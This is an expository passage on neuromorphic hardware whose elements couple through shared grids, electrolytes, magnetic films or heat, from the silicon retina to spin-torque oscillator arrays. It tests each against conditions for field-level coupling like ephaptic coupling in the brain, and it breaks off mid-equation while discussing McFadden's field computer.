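Chip designers try to suppress crosstalk, but some also spread signals between neighbouring circuits on purpose, using a resistive grid in which each node passes part of its signal to the nodes around it. The first grids copied a layer of cells in the retina, and later ones spread synaptic input among spiking neurons. One of these chips comes closer to field-level coupling than any measured case of crosstalk does, although the grids' designers were not trying to imitate ephaptic coupling.

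### The silicon retina

*A Silicon Model of Early Visual Processing* (Mead and Mahowald, 1988) describes a chip that imitates the first layers of the retina. In a vertebrate's eye, photoreceptors turn light into voltages, and horizontal cells average those voltages over a neighbourhood. Bipolar cells pass on the difference between each photoreceptor's voltage and the local average, which lets the eye detect detail in both the bright and dark parts of a scene.

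In many species, gap junctions join the horizontal cells into a continuous sheet through which voltage spreads. Mead and Mahowald copied this sheet, not the fluid between the cells. The original resistive grid therefore models gap junctions, which the definition of ephaptic coupling excludes.

The chip had 48 by 48 pixels on a quarter of a square centimetre of silicon. Each pixel contained a photoreceptor, whose voltage rose with the logarithm of the light intensity, and one node of the grid. Resistors linked the node to its six neighbours, and a conductance (the inverse of a resistance) pulled it towards the voltage of its own photoreceptor. An amplifier output the difference between the photoreceptor and node voltages.

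Each node settles at a voltage between its own photoreceptor's output and the voltages of its neighbours, which depend in turn on their own neighbours. Distant photoreceptors therefore influence each other's pixels without direct connections. Wiring every pair of pixels together would take more than 2.6 million connections, whereas the grid needs fewer than 7,000.

### How far a signal spreads

Mahowald's 1992 thesis, *VLSI Analogs of Neuronal Visual Processing*, works out the spread for a single row of nodes. Let Uₙ be the voltage of node n and Vₙ the voltage of its photoreceptor. R is the resistance between neighbouring nodes, and G is the conductance between each node and its photoreceptor. The currents flowing into a node must add up to zero:

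(Uₙ₋₁ − Uₙ)/R + (Uₙ₊₁ − Uₙ)/R + G(Vₙ − Uₙ) = 0

To find the effect of one photoreceptor, set the voltages of all the others to zero. At their nodes, G then acts as a leak to ground, and the equation becomes

Uₙ₊₁ − (2 + RG)Uₙ + Uₙ₋₁ = 0

Suppose that the voltage changes by the same factor γ from each node to the next. Substituting this gives γ² − (2 + RG)γ + 1 = 0. One solution grows without limit, so the physical one is

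γ = 1 + 1/(2L²) − (1/L)√(1 + 1/(4L²)), where L = 1/√(RG)

L is roughly the number of nodes over which the signal falls to 37 percent of its starting value. L is large when the signal meets little resistance (small R) and when little of it leaks away (small G). If L is 5, γ is about 0.82, so each node has 82 percent of the voltage of the one before, and about 14 percent remains after ten nodes.

The photoreceptor's own node settles at only a fraction 1/√(1 + 4L²) of the photoreceptor's voltage, because current flows between the node and its neighbours. When L is 5, this fraction is about 10 percent, and the nodes on either side reach about 8 percent. Because the network is linear, the voltage at any node is the sum of all the photoreceptor voltages weighted in this way. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. In this example, about 88 percent of the weight comes from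 photoreceptors within ten nodes.

Subtracting this average emphasises edges. Suppose the photoreceptors on one side of an edge are all at 0, those on the other side are all at 1, and L is 5. The first photoreceptor on the bright side then exceeds its node by 0.45, while one ten nodes further in exceeds its node by only 0.06. Mead and Mahowald measured this kind of response when they moved an edge across their chip.

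Each node also has some capacitance to the silicon substrate, so the grid averages over time as well as space. When the researchers suddenly brightened a spot of light, the pixel's output jumped and then fell back as the grid's average rose.

In the 1988 design, the photoreceptors drive the grid but the grid does not affect them. Mahowald and Mead later built a second retina in which the grid's voltage also shifts each photoreceptor's output. As a signal spreads through this grid, the photoreceptors it reaches respond by pulling the grid's voltage back towards their own. Mahowald shows that the decay is still exponential, but with G replaced by G(1 + H), where H measures how strongly the grid affects a photoreceptor. If H were 3, L would fall from 5 to 2.5.

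### Building the grid from transistors

The manufacturing process that Mead and Mahowald used did not provide resistors with high enough resistance, so they built theirs from transistors. Their circuit behaved like a resistor for small voltage differences, but its current levelled off above about 100 millivolts. They considered this an advantage because it limits how much a broken pixel can disturb the rest of the grid.

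Boahen and Andreou (1991), in *A Contrast Sensitive Silicon Retina with Reciprocal Synapses*, used transistors in the subthreshold range as the links. In this range, the current between the two ends of a transistor follows

I = I₀ e^(V_g/ηV_T) × (e^(−V₁/V_T) − e^(−V₂/V_T))

Here V_g is the gate voltage, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, and I₀ is a constant for the transistor. V_T and η have the same meanings as in the crosstalk estimates. The current is proportional to the difference between the two exponentials, not to the difference between V₁ and V₂. The exponentials represent the concentrations of charge carriers at the two ends, so Boahen and Andreou compare the transistor to a porous membrane, through which ions diffuse from higher to lower concentration, and call it a "diffusor".

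If the exponentials take the place of voltages, the transistor obeys Ohm's law, and its gate sets the conductance. Vittoz calls this a pseudo-conductance in *Analog VLSI Signal Processing*. *Linear networks based on transistors* (Vittoz and Arreguit, 1993) gives the general result that transistors alone can reproduce any network of linear resistors, as long as the signals of interest are currents. The method also compresses the voltage range, since a hundredfold change in the exponential at one end of a transistor requires only about 120 millivolts.

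Gate voltages also make the spread easy to adjust. In a diffusor grid, one set of transistors links the nodes and another provides the leak. Raising the gate voltage of the linking transistors by about 50 millivolts quadruples their conductance, which doubles L.

### A gamma rhythm in silicon

Arthur and Boahen (2007), in *Synchrony in Silicon*, used a diffusor grid to make spiking neurons fire together in a gamma rhythm. Their chip has a 16-by-16 array of inhibitory interneurons. When one fires, its synapse circuit sends the grid a current that rises over several milliseconds and then decays. The grid spreads inhibition to the neuron's neighbours and back to the neuron itself. The neurons' output therefore feeds directly into the grid, but as synaptic current rather than the current across their membranes.

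Synchrony develops as follows:

1. Some interneurons reach threshold and fire.
2. The inhibition they cause takes time to build up, so other neurons close to threshold can still fire with them.
3. Once the inhibition is strong, it holds back any neuron that has not yet fired. It has little effect on neurons that have just fired, because this type of inhibition grows with the neuron's own voltage.
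4. The inhibition fades, and the neurons reach threshold again at about the same time.

Arthur and Boahen first restricted the grid so that each neuron inhibited only itself. Given the same input, the neurons fired at rates from 16 to 72 hertz, because small transistors are never quite identical. The researchers then let the inhibition spread across the whole array. With a rise time of 11.7 milliseconds, the neurons synchronised at 38 hertz, with a vector strength (the population equivalent of the vector length measured in single cells) of 0.83. With a rise time of 0.1 milliseconds and about the same total inhibition, the vector strength was only 0.18.

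Synchrony therefore required a delay as well as spread-out inhibition. The period of the rhythm increased with the rise time, but changing the strength of the synapses nearly tenfold barely altered it. The brain's endogenous field reaches other neurons with no appreciable delay, so it could not synchronise them by this mechanism on its own, although the slow charging of their membranes would delay its effect.

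The coupling is also far stronger than ephaptic coupling. One inhibitory spike at the most sensitive part of a neuron's cycle lengthened a 38-millisecond interval by more than 8 milliseconds. The strongest field in the 2011 slice experiments produced a vector length of only 0.145. Strong inhibition on the chip silenced more than half of the interneurons, because the most excitable ones kept the rest from firing.

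The chip also contains excitatory neurons, which drive the interneurons through a second grid and receive inhibition through the first. Arthur and Boahen stimulated two circular patches of 145 excitatory neurons each to test whether the distance between the patches affected how closely their rhythms matched. Distance had little effect when inhibition spread over 4.4 nodes or more, but when it spread over fewer nodes, the rhythms of more distant patches matched less closely.

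Arthur and Boahen call this synchrony "binding", after the hypothesis that gamma rhythms bind an object's features. Local coupling can group neurons this way, but a global clock can't, because it would synchronise all the patches. The experiment doesn't explain how grouped signals could become one experience.

### Neurogrid and Braindrop

Neurogrid, Stanford's board of mixed-signal chips, also spreads synaptic input between neighbouring neurons, mainly to reduce digital traffic. According to Stanford, digital communication limits how many synaptic connections the system can activate each second, whereas an analog wire can sum additional inputs. The grid spreads the input from one synapse circuit, so one digital spike can affect a whole neighbourhood of neurons. The neurons send their spikes out over the digital network, and those spikes affect the grid only if the network routes them back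 to a synapse.

Braindrop, a later chip from the same laboratory, takes this approach further. *Braindrop* (Neckar, Fok and colleagues, 2018) describes 4,096 neurons on 0.65 square millimetres of silicon, with one synapse circuit for every four neurons. Currents from these circuits enter a hexagonal diffusor grid, decay exponentially as they spread, and drive the neurons.

Braindrop uses the activity of many neurons to represent a quantity with several components, such as a position on a map. Each neuron has a preferred direction, to which it responds most strongly. The chip sets these directions by feeding the components into its resistive grid at a few places called tap points. A neuron near the north tap responds most strongly to north, one near the east tap to east, and one halfway between them to north-east, because it receives both currents equally. This avoids the large amount of memory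 and traffic needed to give each neuron its own digitally stored weights.

Neckar and colleagues found that four tap points were enough to give 256 neurons a good spread of preferred directions in two dimensions. For 90 percent of directions, at least one neuron's preferred direction was within about 4 degrees. A neuron's position therefore affects what it computes, as it does in brain tissue. However, the grid carries only the inputs specified in the program. As in Neurogrid, the neurons' output leaves the analog circuit as spikes. Digital circuits weight and add up these spikes and may then send the result to tap points elsewhere on the chip.

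### How a grid differs from tissue

When the grid is fine enough to treat as continuous, its voltage obeys

∇²U = (U − V)/L²

with distance measured in nodes. The potential in brain tissue obeys Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = −s/σ. Both equations describe a signal that spreads smoothly from its sources and adds to the signals from other sources. The main mathematical difference is the term U/L², which comes from the leak. Tissue has no comparable leak to ground.

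Because of the leak, the signal fades much faster with distance in a grid than in tissue. The potential of a point source in tissue falls as 1/r, so it is a tenth as large at 50 node spacings as at 5. In a row of nodes with a decay length L of 5 node spacings, the voltage falls to about 1/8,000 of its value over the same distance. A larger L extends the signal's reach but makes it fall too slowly near the source, so no single L follows 1/r over a wide range.

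Even without the leak, the grids on these chips would not reproduce the 1/r fall in potential, because they are flat. Current from a point in a flat sheet spreads out in a circle rather than a sphere. If the sheet were grounded only at its distant edges, the potential would fall with the logarithm of distance, much more slowly than 1/r.

The currents entering the grid also differ from those in tissue. The synapse circuits in Arthur and Boahen's chip add current at one node without withdrawing it from another, so they do not form dipoles. Two neurons on the chip therefore cannot cancel each other by pointing in opposite directions, as two pyramidal cells can.

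A silicon neuron also responds to the signal at its own node, while a biological neuron responds to differences in potential along its length. If the potential rose equally everywhere around a biological neuron, its membrane voltage would soon return to normal, and there would be no lasting effect on firing. But an equal rise in inhibition across Arthur and Boahen's grid would slow every neuron.

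The largest difference is that the grid in the three spiking designs delivers the synaptic signals themselves, whereas the brain's field acts alongside synapses. A map of the grid's activity might still resemble a map of the local field potential, since that potential also comes largely from synaptic currents. But switching off the grid would remove synaptic connections, while cancelling the field in tissue would ideally leave every synapse working.

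### Applying the four conditions

In each of these grids, many elements share the same grid without a dedicated connection between each pair, and the grid sums their signals. The grids therefore meet the first two conditions for field-level coupling, if a network of separate links counts as a shared medium. Whether it does also affects whether wired coupling can replace a field.

Resistive grids also meet the position condition, though position here means a place in the network, not a distance in space. Lengthening the links would change nothing if their resistance stayed the same. Whether a grid meets the condition also depends on how far the signal spreads. When Arthur and Boahen spread inhibition across the whole array, a neuron's position made little difference, and the grid behaved much like the common wire in a winner-take-all circuit. With a shorter spread, the same chip clearly met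 the condition.

Only some of these designs meet the feedback condition. The 1988 retina fails it because the grid does not affect its photoreceptors. Mahowald and Mead's later retina meets it, and Boahen and Andreou's, which models synapses in both directions between photoreceptors and horizontal cells, probably does too. None of these retinas contains spiking neurons. In Neurogrid and Braindrop, the neurons' output can return to the grid only through digital routing, so the grid alone does not complete the feedback loop.

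Arthur and Boahen's chip meets all four conditions with spiking neurons when current spreads only a short distance. Its interneurons put current into a shared grid, the grid sums that current according to position, and the summed current changes the timing of the same neurons' next spikes. The experiments measured the effects of distance and feedback. The chip therefore counts as field-level coupling, but it reproduces synaptic inhibition rather than the influence of an extracellular field.

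The chip also has some of the features Godfrey-Smith requires of a conscious machine. Its rhythm is a real, large-scale pattern of electrical activity, and the layout of the grid can affect which neurons join it. But the rhythm consists of spikes and the synaptic currents they trigger, so it is hard to treat as partly distinct from the network. The chip cannot sense or act either, so it has no point of view in his sense.

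### What would make a closer match

A chip could imitate the brain's field more closely with a second grid alongside its ordinary synapses. Each silicon neuron would send a scaled copy of its membrane currents into this grid, including currents too small to cause a spike. It would add current at one node and withdraw the same amount from another, as the two ends of a pyramidal cell do. A circuit would also measure the voltage difference between those two nodes and add a small current, proportional to that difference, to the neuron's membrane.

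With these connections, a neuron's orientation would matter as well as its position. Neurons active together would produce a strong signal if they pointed the same way, but their signals would cancel if they pointed in opposite directions. The links could also conduct better in one direction than another, as tissue does in places. *A Basic Property of MOS Transistors* (Vittoz, 2004) lists direction-dependent diffusion networks and the two-dimensional emulation of physical media among the uses of transistor grids.

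The third dimension is harder to add. Neckar and colleagues suggest building a three-dimensional diffusor by thinning several chips, stacking them and joining them with many vertical connections. They want to give neurons a wider range of preferred directions, but the same structure could imitate volume conduction if designers removed the leak inside the stack and grounded only its outer surface.

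Several flat grids with different values of L could achieve a similar result for neurons in one plane. For example, each grid's L could be four times that of the one before, with each neuron's current into a grid inversely proportional to that grid's L. In the continuous approximation, the combined signal would then stay within about 1 percent of 1/r at distances well above the shortest L and well below the longest. This would take more circuitry than a single grid but would not require stacking.

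The strength of the coupling would also need to be realistic. On Arthur and Boahen's chip, differences between transistors alone made some neurons fire more than four times as fast as others. A coupling as weak as the brain's would probably be undetectable in any single neuron's firing rate, so researchers would have to look for it in the timing of thousands of spikes, as in the proposed test for crosstalk.

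Such a chip would allow an experiment that is very difficult in living tissue. Researchers could turn off the second grid by lowering its gate voltages, leave every synapse unchanged, and compare the network's rhythms with and without the coupling. They could then gradually strengthen the coupling to find out how strong it must be to change the network's behavior.

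## Devices that interact through a shared medium

Some devices influence one another through a continuous material that they all touch, such as salt water, a magnetic film or the solid under a chip. In a resistive grid, by contrast, designers place a component between each pair of neighbouring nodes. Some designers of shared-medium devices had the brain in mind, while others were studying how oscillators synchronise.

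### Organic transistors in salt water

Gkoupidenis, Koutsouras and Malliaras (2017), in *Neuromorphic device architectures with global connectivity through electrolyte gating*, put 16 devices in one bath of sodium chloride solution. In each device, a square of PEDOT:PSS, a polymer that conducts both ions and electronic charge, joins an input wire to an output wire. The square is 50 micrometres wide and about half a micrometre thick. Insulation covers the wires, so only the polymer touches the solution. The squares form a 4-by-4 grid with 5 millimetres between neighbours. A silver electrode in the solution serves as a gate.

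The polymer conducts because positive electronic charges, called holes, move along its chains. Fixed negative charges in the polymer balance the holes. If the solution becomes more positive than the polymer, sodium ions enter the polymer and balance the fixed charges instead. Holes then leave through the wires and the conductivity falls. *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Bioelectronics* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the ions fill the whole film, whereas charge in an ordinary transistor stays at the surface.

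Ions take time to fill the film, which behaves like a capacitor charging through the resistance of the solution. With typical values for the polymer's volumetric capacitance (40 farads per cubic centimetre) and the solution's conductivity (about 1 S/m), the film's capacitance is about 50 nanofarads and the resistance about 8 kilohms, so charging takes around 0.4 milliseconds. In a solution a hundred times more dilute, it would take nearly 40 milliseconds, within the range that Bikson and colleagues measured for neurons.

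### The experimenter's gate and the devices' own signals

Most of the 2017 experiments used the gate. Raising its voltage from 0 to 700 millivolts suppressed the output of every device, and the electrode's location made almost no difference. When the gate voltage rose and fell once every 1,000 seconds, all the devices in unison let through more and then less of their local input. Gkoupidenis and colleagues compare this to hormones and slow brain rhythms, which regulate many neurons at once.

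However, a voltage generator controls the gate, and the devices do not contribute to its signal. Removing 15 of the 16 devices from the bath would leave the remaining one behaving much as before. The gate is therefore more like stimulation through the scalp than an endogenous field.

The researchers also disconnected the gate and sent a 100-millivolt pulse lasting 50 milliseconds to the input of one device. The pulse changed the current through the other devices, although no wire joined them. The change was about 5 percent as large as a device's response to a pulse at its own input. It fell to about 2 percent when the solution was a hundred times more dilute and practically disappeared in deionised water, as expected if ions carry the effect.

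The effects of several devices also add up. The researchers sent pulses to three devices and measured the output of a fourth, which was largest when the three pulses arrived together. This combined response was slightly larger than the sum of the responses to the separate pulses.

Position probably matters little at this spacing. Most of the resistance to an ionic current is close to the squares, where the current enters or leaves through a small area. In a deep bath, moving two devices from 5 to 15 millimetres apart would raise the total resistance between them by only about 0.2 percent. Distance would matter much more if the devices were tens of micrometres apart.

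The array lacks feedback because external equipment fixes the voltages on both wires of each device. A pulse from a neighbour therefore changes the current through a device but hardly changes the voltage that the device applies to the solution. The coupling between devices is real and does not depend on the gate, but the signals it transmits come from the experimenter.

In 2019 Koutsouras, Gkoupidenis and colleagues studied global oscillations in more detail. They gave the devices independent random inputs and applied an oscillating voltage to the shared electrolyte. Advanced Science News' *Brain connections* reports that the outputs locked to the oscillation. The researchers call the result functional connectivity, a term neuroscientists use for correlated activity between brain areas. But a shared input can produce such correlations even if the devices don't affect one another, so the result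 is not evidence of mutual coupling.

### When engineers remove the coupling

A shared electrolyte is often a nuisance for designers of dense arrays. Lee and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that as the spacing between devices shrinks, ions can disturb the conductance stored in neighbouring devices. Trenches, separate patches of electrolyte, and solid electrolytes through which ions diffuse slowly could reduce this problem, but they often make the devices slower to switch.

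In *Ion Compensation-Assisted Photolithography Enables High-Resolution Electrolytes for Neuromorphic Transistors*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used ultraviolet light to pattern a gel electrolyte with features as small as 2 micrometres. They then soaked the gel in lithium chloride to restore the ions it needs. Patterning reduced crosstalk between devices by 97.6 percent compared with an unpatterned layer.

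Lee and colleagues use the coupling within a single branching piece of polymer. In their Y-shaped networks, a voltage on one branch redistributes the ions around the others, so the current depends on which branch receives the voltage and the network partly gates itself. This self-gating is closer to feedback than anything in the 2017 array, but the polymer also joins the branches directly. In another branching network, which classifies heartbeats, part of the feedback passes through an external delay line.

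### Oscillators that share a magnetic film

Magnetic oscillators provide much stronger evidence of mutual coupling. In a spin-torque oscillator, a steady current carries electrons whose spins mostly point the same way. These electrons exert a twisting force on the magnetisation of a thin layer, making it rotate about its resting direction, often billions of times a second. This rotation varies the device's resistance, which produces a microwave voltage.

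Two oscillators on the same magnetic film can interact through spin waves, which are ripples in the film's magnetisation. They can also interact through their magnetic dipole fields, which extend across gaps in the film. In 2005 two research groups reported that pairs of oscillators within half a micrometre of each other on a shared film locked to the same frequency.

Matthew Pufall and colleagues then used an ion beam to cut the film between such a pair. The locking stopped, and each oscillator picked up a much weaker signal from the other. They concluded that spin waves had carried most of the coupling. In Chiang and colleagues' hippocampal slices, by contrast, waves of neural activity crossed the cut.

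Dipole fields can also synchronise oscillators without spin waves. In 2015 Nicolas Locatelli and colleagues demonstrated this with a pair of vortex oscillators, in which the magnetisation circulates around a small core. The two synchronised even though their natural frequencies differed considerably. The coupling strength depended on each vortex's magnetic configuration, much as the combined field of two pyramidal cells depends on which way each cell points.

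Such oscillators typically run at hundreds of megahertz, where the wavelength in air is tens of centimetres or more. They are much closer together than that, so the field between them is quasi-static, like the brain's. This field is also very local, because a magnetic dipole's field falls with the cube of distance. In a large square grid of identical dipoles all pointing straight up, each dipole's eight nearest neighbours supply about 60 percent of the field it receives from the others.

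Shared films have allowed much larger arrays. Johan Åkerman's group at the University of Gothenburg synchronised nine oscillators in 2017 and an 8-by-8 grid of 64 in 2020. In a January 2025 preprint, the group reported synchronising up to 105,000. The microwave signal became purer as the arrays grew, as expected when oscillators lock to one another.

These arrays meet all four conditions for field-level coupling. The oscillators share a film, each responds to the combined waves from the others, and the coupling depends on their spacing. Neighbouring oscillators also alter each other's rhythms, so the array synchronises without an outside signal.

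But the oscillators are poor models of neurons. They rotate continuously instead of building up input to a threshold, as neurons do. Their coupling is also far stronger than the brain's, since it forces them to share a frequency. The medium also matters for field theories of consciousness. The much larger arrays couple through spin waves, which are changes in a material's magnetisation, so Locatelli's pair is a clearer case of coupling through an electromagnetic field.

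Magnetic oscillators do not need a shared medium to perform a brain-like task either. In 2018 Miguel Romera, Julie Grollier and colleagues trained four of them, coupled through electrical connections, to recognise spoken vowels.

### Oscillators that heat one another

Spiking devices made from vanadium dioxide can interact through heat. The material insulates at room temperature but conducts like a metal above about 68 degrees Celsius. In a typical circuit, a capacitor charges until enough current flows through a small piece of the material to heat it past this temperature. The capacitor then discharges in a spike, the material cools, and the cycle repeats. When one device spikes, some of its heat spreads through the solid underneath and brings nearby devices closer to their next spike.

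Heat from a small steady source on the surface of a thick solid spreads in the same way as current injected into a chip's substrate. If the source gives off power P and the solid has thermal conductivity κ, the temperature at a distance r rises by

ΔT = P/(2πκr)

On sapphire, which has a thermal conductivity of about 35 watts per metre per kelvin, a 1-milliwatt heat source warms a point 1 micrometre away by about 4.5 degrees and a point 10 micrometres away by about half a degree. The warming from several sources adds up.

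Unlike the brain's electric field, heat spreads slowly and lingers after the current stops, so rapid temperature changes do not reach far. In sapphire, a temperature oscillation at 1 megahertz fades to 37 percent of its strength over about 2 micrometres, while one at 10 kilohertz takes about 18 micrometres to fade as much. Every active device warms its surroundings, so the heat from two devices cannot cancel as the fields of two opposed dipoles can. Too much heat can still silence a device by preventing it from cooling enough to reset.

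In 2023 Erbin Qiu, Ivan Schuller and colleagues reported that two neighbouring vanadium dioxide oscillators synchronised through heat. Depending on the driving voltage, the devices spiked one for one, or one spiked twice for each spike of the other. At intermediate voltages, the pair switched randomly between these two patterns. In 2024 the group showed that such devices could also pass signals along a chain by heat alone.

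Of the devices built so far, these most closely resemble spiking neurons in a shared medium. In the experiments, the devices influenced each other only when they were close together. But experiments on a pair cannot show how a device responds to the summed activity of a population. In 2024, Yuan-Hang Zhang, Massimiliano Di Ventra and colleagues simulated large networks of these devices. In their model, the strength of the thermal coupling helped determine whether activity became ordered across the whole network.

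### Models that give each neuron a field

Some neuron models include an electric field as an extra variable. Nguessap, Roque and Ferreira (2025), in *Modulation of Neuronal Firing Modes by Electric Fields*, add one to the FitzHugh-Nagumo model, which represents a neuron with a membrane voltage x and a slower current y. Following earlier work by Jun Ma and colleagues, they let the field E change according to

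dE/dt = ky + E_ext

where k is a constant and E_ext represents a field applied from outside. The field then affects the neuron by adding rE to the rate at which y changes, where r sets the strength of the effect.

E grows while y is positive and keeps its value when y returns to zero, so it acts more like a slow memory of past activity than like the brain's quasi-static field. When r and k were large, the simulated neuron stopped firing and its variables eventually grew without limit. The researchers excluded those cases as unrealistic.

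The derivation also treats the membrane as a charged plate in an insulator. In salty fluid, ions gather near a charged surface and screen its field within about a nanometre. The charged-plate formula leaves out the currents in the fluid that produce the extracellular field.

*Dynamic effects of electric fields in a hybrid-coupled thermosensitive neuronal network* (Nguessap, Roque and Ferreira, 2025) places many of these neurons in a ring. Each neuron has electrical connections to its nearest neighbours and chemical synapses with neurons further away. In the simulations, a slow field applied to part of the ring could create or suppress chimera-like states, in which some neurons synchronise while others do not. Fast fields had a negligible effect.

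The paper describes E as representing ephaptic effects, but each neuron's E depends only on that neuron's own current and the applied field. The neurons can affect one another only through the synapses and electrical connections. The ring therefore models neurons in an outside field, each with its own separate field, rather than neurons that share one. The single-neuron study also simulates a pair of neurons coupled partly through their field variables, which lets one neuron's field affect the other, but through a link written specifically for that pair.

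Researchers have also modelled fields by joining neuron circuits with capacitors or inductors. Much of this work, including studies by Ma's group, is simulated, but in 2014 Nikhil Shukla, Suman Datta and colleagues built vanadium dioxide oscillators that synchronised through a capacitor. Such a capacitor is a dedicated connection, so it does not meet the first condition. Coupling every pair among 1,000 neurons this way would take 499,500 capacitors, and the designer would have to choose each one's capacitance to reproduce the effect of distance. An inductor wired between two circuits has the same limitation. Two separate coils linked by a magnetic field come closer to a shared medium, because moving one coil changes the coupling.

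### Ions that stay inside the device

A device can use moving ions, as neurons do, without sharing them with other devices. In October 2025 a team led by Joshua Yang at the University of Southern California reported artificial neurons based on diffusive memristors. According to USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025), silver ions moving in an oxide generate the neurons' electrical pulses, and each neuron fits in the space of one transistor.

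In a diffusive memristor, a voltage gathers silver into a conducting path, which breaks up when the voltage is removed. This resembles the opening and closing of ion channels, so it may be relevant to Godfrey-Smith's requirement for parts that work like cell membranes. But the ions in one device do not reach the next, and the university describes no other medium that connects them. Yang plans to integrate many of the devices next, which might couple them unintentionally through heat or stray capacitance.

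*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of physical neural computing, describes another design, in which ions move through extremely narrow fluid-filled slits. Two slits act as a neuron's sodium and potassium channels, and an electronic feedback loop joins them to produce spikes. The survey presents this as a demonstration, but the original 2021 work by Paul Robin, Nikita Kavokine and Lydéric Bocquet was a modelling study. The fluid carries current within one artificial neuron and does not connect it to others.

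### Which devices meet the conditions

The table treats the two ways of using the electrolyte array separately, because the gate and the devices' own inputs give different results.

| System | Built or simulated | Shared medium | Sums activity | Depends on position | Feeds back on the elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrolyte array controlled by a gate | Built | Yes | No | Practically no | No |
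| Electrolyte array with the gate disconnected | Built | Yes | Yes | Probably very little at 5 mm | No |
| Large magnetic arrays | Built | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pair of vortex oscillators | Built | Yes | Not tested beyond a pair | Yes | Yes |
| Pair of heat-coupled oscillators | Built | Yes | Not tested beyond a pair | Yes | Yes |
| Ring of neurons with field variables | Simulated | No | No | No | Only within each neuron |
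| Oscillators joined by a capacitor | Built | No | Not through a medium | No | Yes |
| USC's diffusive memristor neurons | Built | No | No | No | No |

The electrolyte array could meet the fourth condition if its passive squares were replaced with devices that spike. In their 2026 review, Lee and colleagues describe one such device, a neuron made from a single organic transistor, which starts to discharge when its voltage passes about 0.45 volts. Its voltage rises and falls by itself under a steady input, so a signal from the electrolyte could change when it next spikes, and that spike would affect the electrolyte.

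No published experiment appears to have tested whether a group of these neurons synchronises through a common electrolyte. Researchers could place several dozen in one layer of gel, tens of micrometres apart, with no wires between them. For comparison, they could use Zhang and colleagues' method to divide the gel under an otherwise identical array into separate islands. Diluting the electrolyte would be a less reliable control, because ion concentration can itself change how fast organic neurons fire.

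The experiment would also need to separate the effect of voltage from that of drifting ions, as the brain-slice experiments did. A voltage would affect a neighbouring device within milliseconds, long before ions could diffuse to it.

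## Proposals for hardware built around its own electromagnetic field

The field theorists Colin Hales and Johnjoe McFadden have proposed machines in which an electromagnetic field does part of the computing. Hales wants to reproduce the electrical physics of neurons in other materials, while McFadden wants to add a field to digital electronics. Neither appears to have reported a working device, but simple physics gives a rough idea of what such a device would need.

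### Hales's neuromimetic chip

Hales describes his chip in *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*. The chip would use inorganic materials to reproduce the physics by which excitable membranes signal, without an abstract model of a neuron. Hales calls this approach "physics replication". The chip's currents would produce quasi-static electric and magnetic fields that affect how it works. A large enough version should produce a signal like an EEG.

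The design draws on an earlier computational study of the electrodynamics of living tissue. Such a study can identify the currents that produce the brain's field, but it cannot show that an inorganic device would generate the same currents.

Hales (2022) wrote in an August mailing-list post, *Fwd: Neuromorphic Chips*, that he was building a model of one patch of membrane at more than 50,000 times life size, with a single "ion channel" in the middle. He was calibrating the equipment that positions its sensor and expected to end the argument about his approach that year. He does not appear to have built a chip, or to have published any measurements from the model since.

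In a model 50,000 times life size, a membrane 5 nanometres thick becomes a quarter of a millimetre thick. If the voltage across it is still 70 millivolts, the field inside falls from 14 million V/m to 280 V/m. The model might therefore copy the shape of a neuron's field but not its strength, and even if it worked, Hales would need to explain which of the two matters. A cell body at this scale would be about a metre wide, so a network would require a much smaller device.

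Hales also writes that such fields "compute cognition" when placed inside one another. The first useful test of this claim would need at least two patches, with the field of one measurably changing the current in the other.

Hales's claim to use no model is also doubtful, because the builder still has to decide which features of a membrane to copy. An analog neuron charges a real capacitor, though he says that neuromorphic computers involve none of the brain's signalling physics. Other engineers also claim to copy the physics of neurons. USC Viterbi calls its ion-based artificial neurons "a physical replication of the biological process", and Northwestern University's *Printed Neurons Communicate With Living Brain Cells* describes printed devices whose signals can activate cells in slices of mouse brain. Hales's proposal is unusual because it also requires devices to reproduce the field around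 a neuron and respond to it.

Hales and Ericson (2022), in *Electromagnetism’s Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, suggest, as future work, generating the brain's electromagnetic signalling in silicon. They argue that the brain is electromagnetic at every level, down to its atoms, but concede that present physics does not explain why any field should have experiences. An ordinary processor is also electromagnetic down to its atoms, so the theory needs to specify which organisation of fields produces experience, and they leave this open.

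### McFadden's hybrid computer

In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden outlines a three-layer hybrid digital-electromagnetic computer, which he calls HyDEMF. He describes the architecture as "very sketchy".

| Layer | What it does | Components McFadden suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Runs conventional programs and neural networks, and generates the field | Reconfigurable and custom chips; neural processing units that also produce oscillating signals; circuits with field sensors |
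| Field | Combines signals through interference | Dielectric resonators; processors made from metamaterials (materials structured to control waves); adjustable waveguides; antennas embedded in the logic circuits |
| Interaction | Lets the field alter the logic | Field-sensitive transistors or spintronic (magnetic) components; combined optical and electromagnetic elements; quantum-dot or other nanoscale field detectors |

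McFadden gives no operating frequency, field strength or dimensions, so nobody could yet build or simulate the machine as described. The resonators, waveguides and antennas he proposes are also a problem because they work with electromagnetic waves, whereas the brain's field is quasi-static. For a few wavelengths to fit across a silicon chip 1 centimetre wide, the field would have to oscillate at about 30 gigahertz. A signal would then take more than three cycles to cross the chip, so the field at any point would mix signals that left their sources at different times. The field would no longer combine everything happening at one moment, which is the property McFadden values most in the brain's field.

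Another drawback of waveguides is that they confine a wave to a chosen path. The more precisely they direct the field, the more they resemble dedicated wires.

McFadden hopes that field computing will save energy by reducing wiring and by coordinating elements without making them fire. He compares the brain's 20 watts with the 28 megawatts of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, but admits that nobody knows why the brain is so efficient. Maintaining a brain-like field would take little power, since a field of 2 V/m throughout 1.4 litres of tissue with a conductivity of 0.4 S/m would dissipate only about 2 milliwatts. It does not follow that the field does any computing that would otherwise need more energy.

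He acknowledges several engineering problems. Outside signals could disturb the field, so the machine might need shielding and error correction. Engineers would have to develop logic gates that respond to fields, and there is no established way to train such a system. Shielding would not remove all the noise, because much of it would come from the machine's own logic layer. A gate sensitive enough to detect the shared field would also respond to crosstalk from the nearest digital wire.

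Training may be easier than McFadden suggests. In a quasi-static field, the voltage at receiver i is a weighted sum of the source currents:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ Iⱼ

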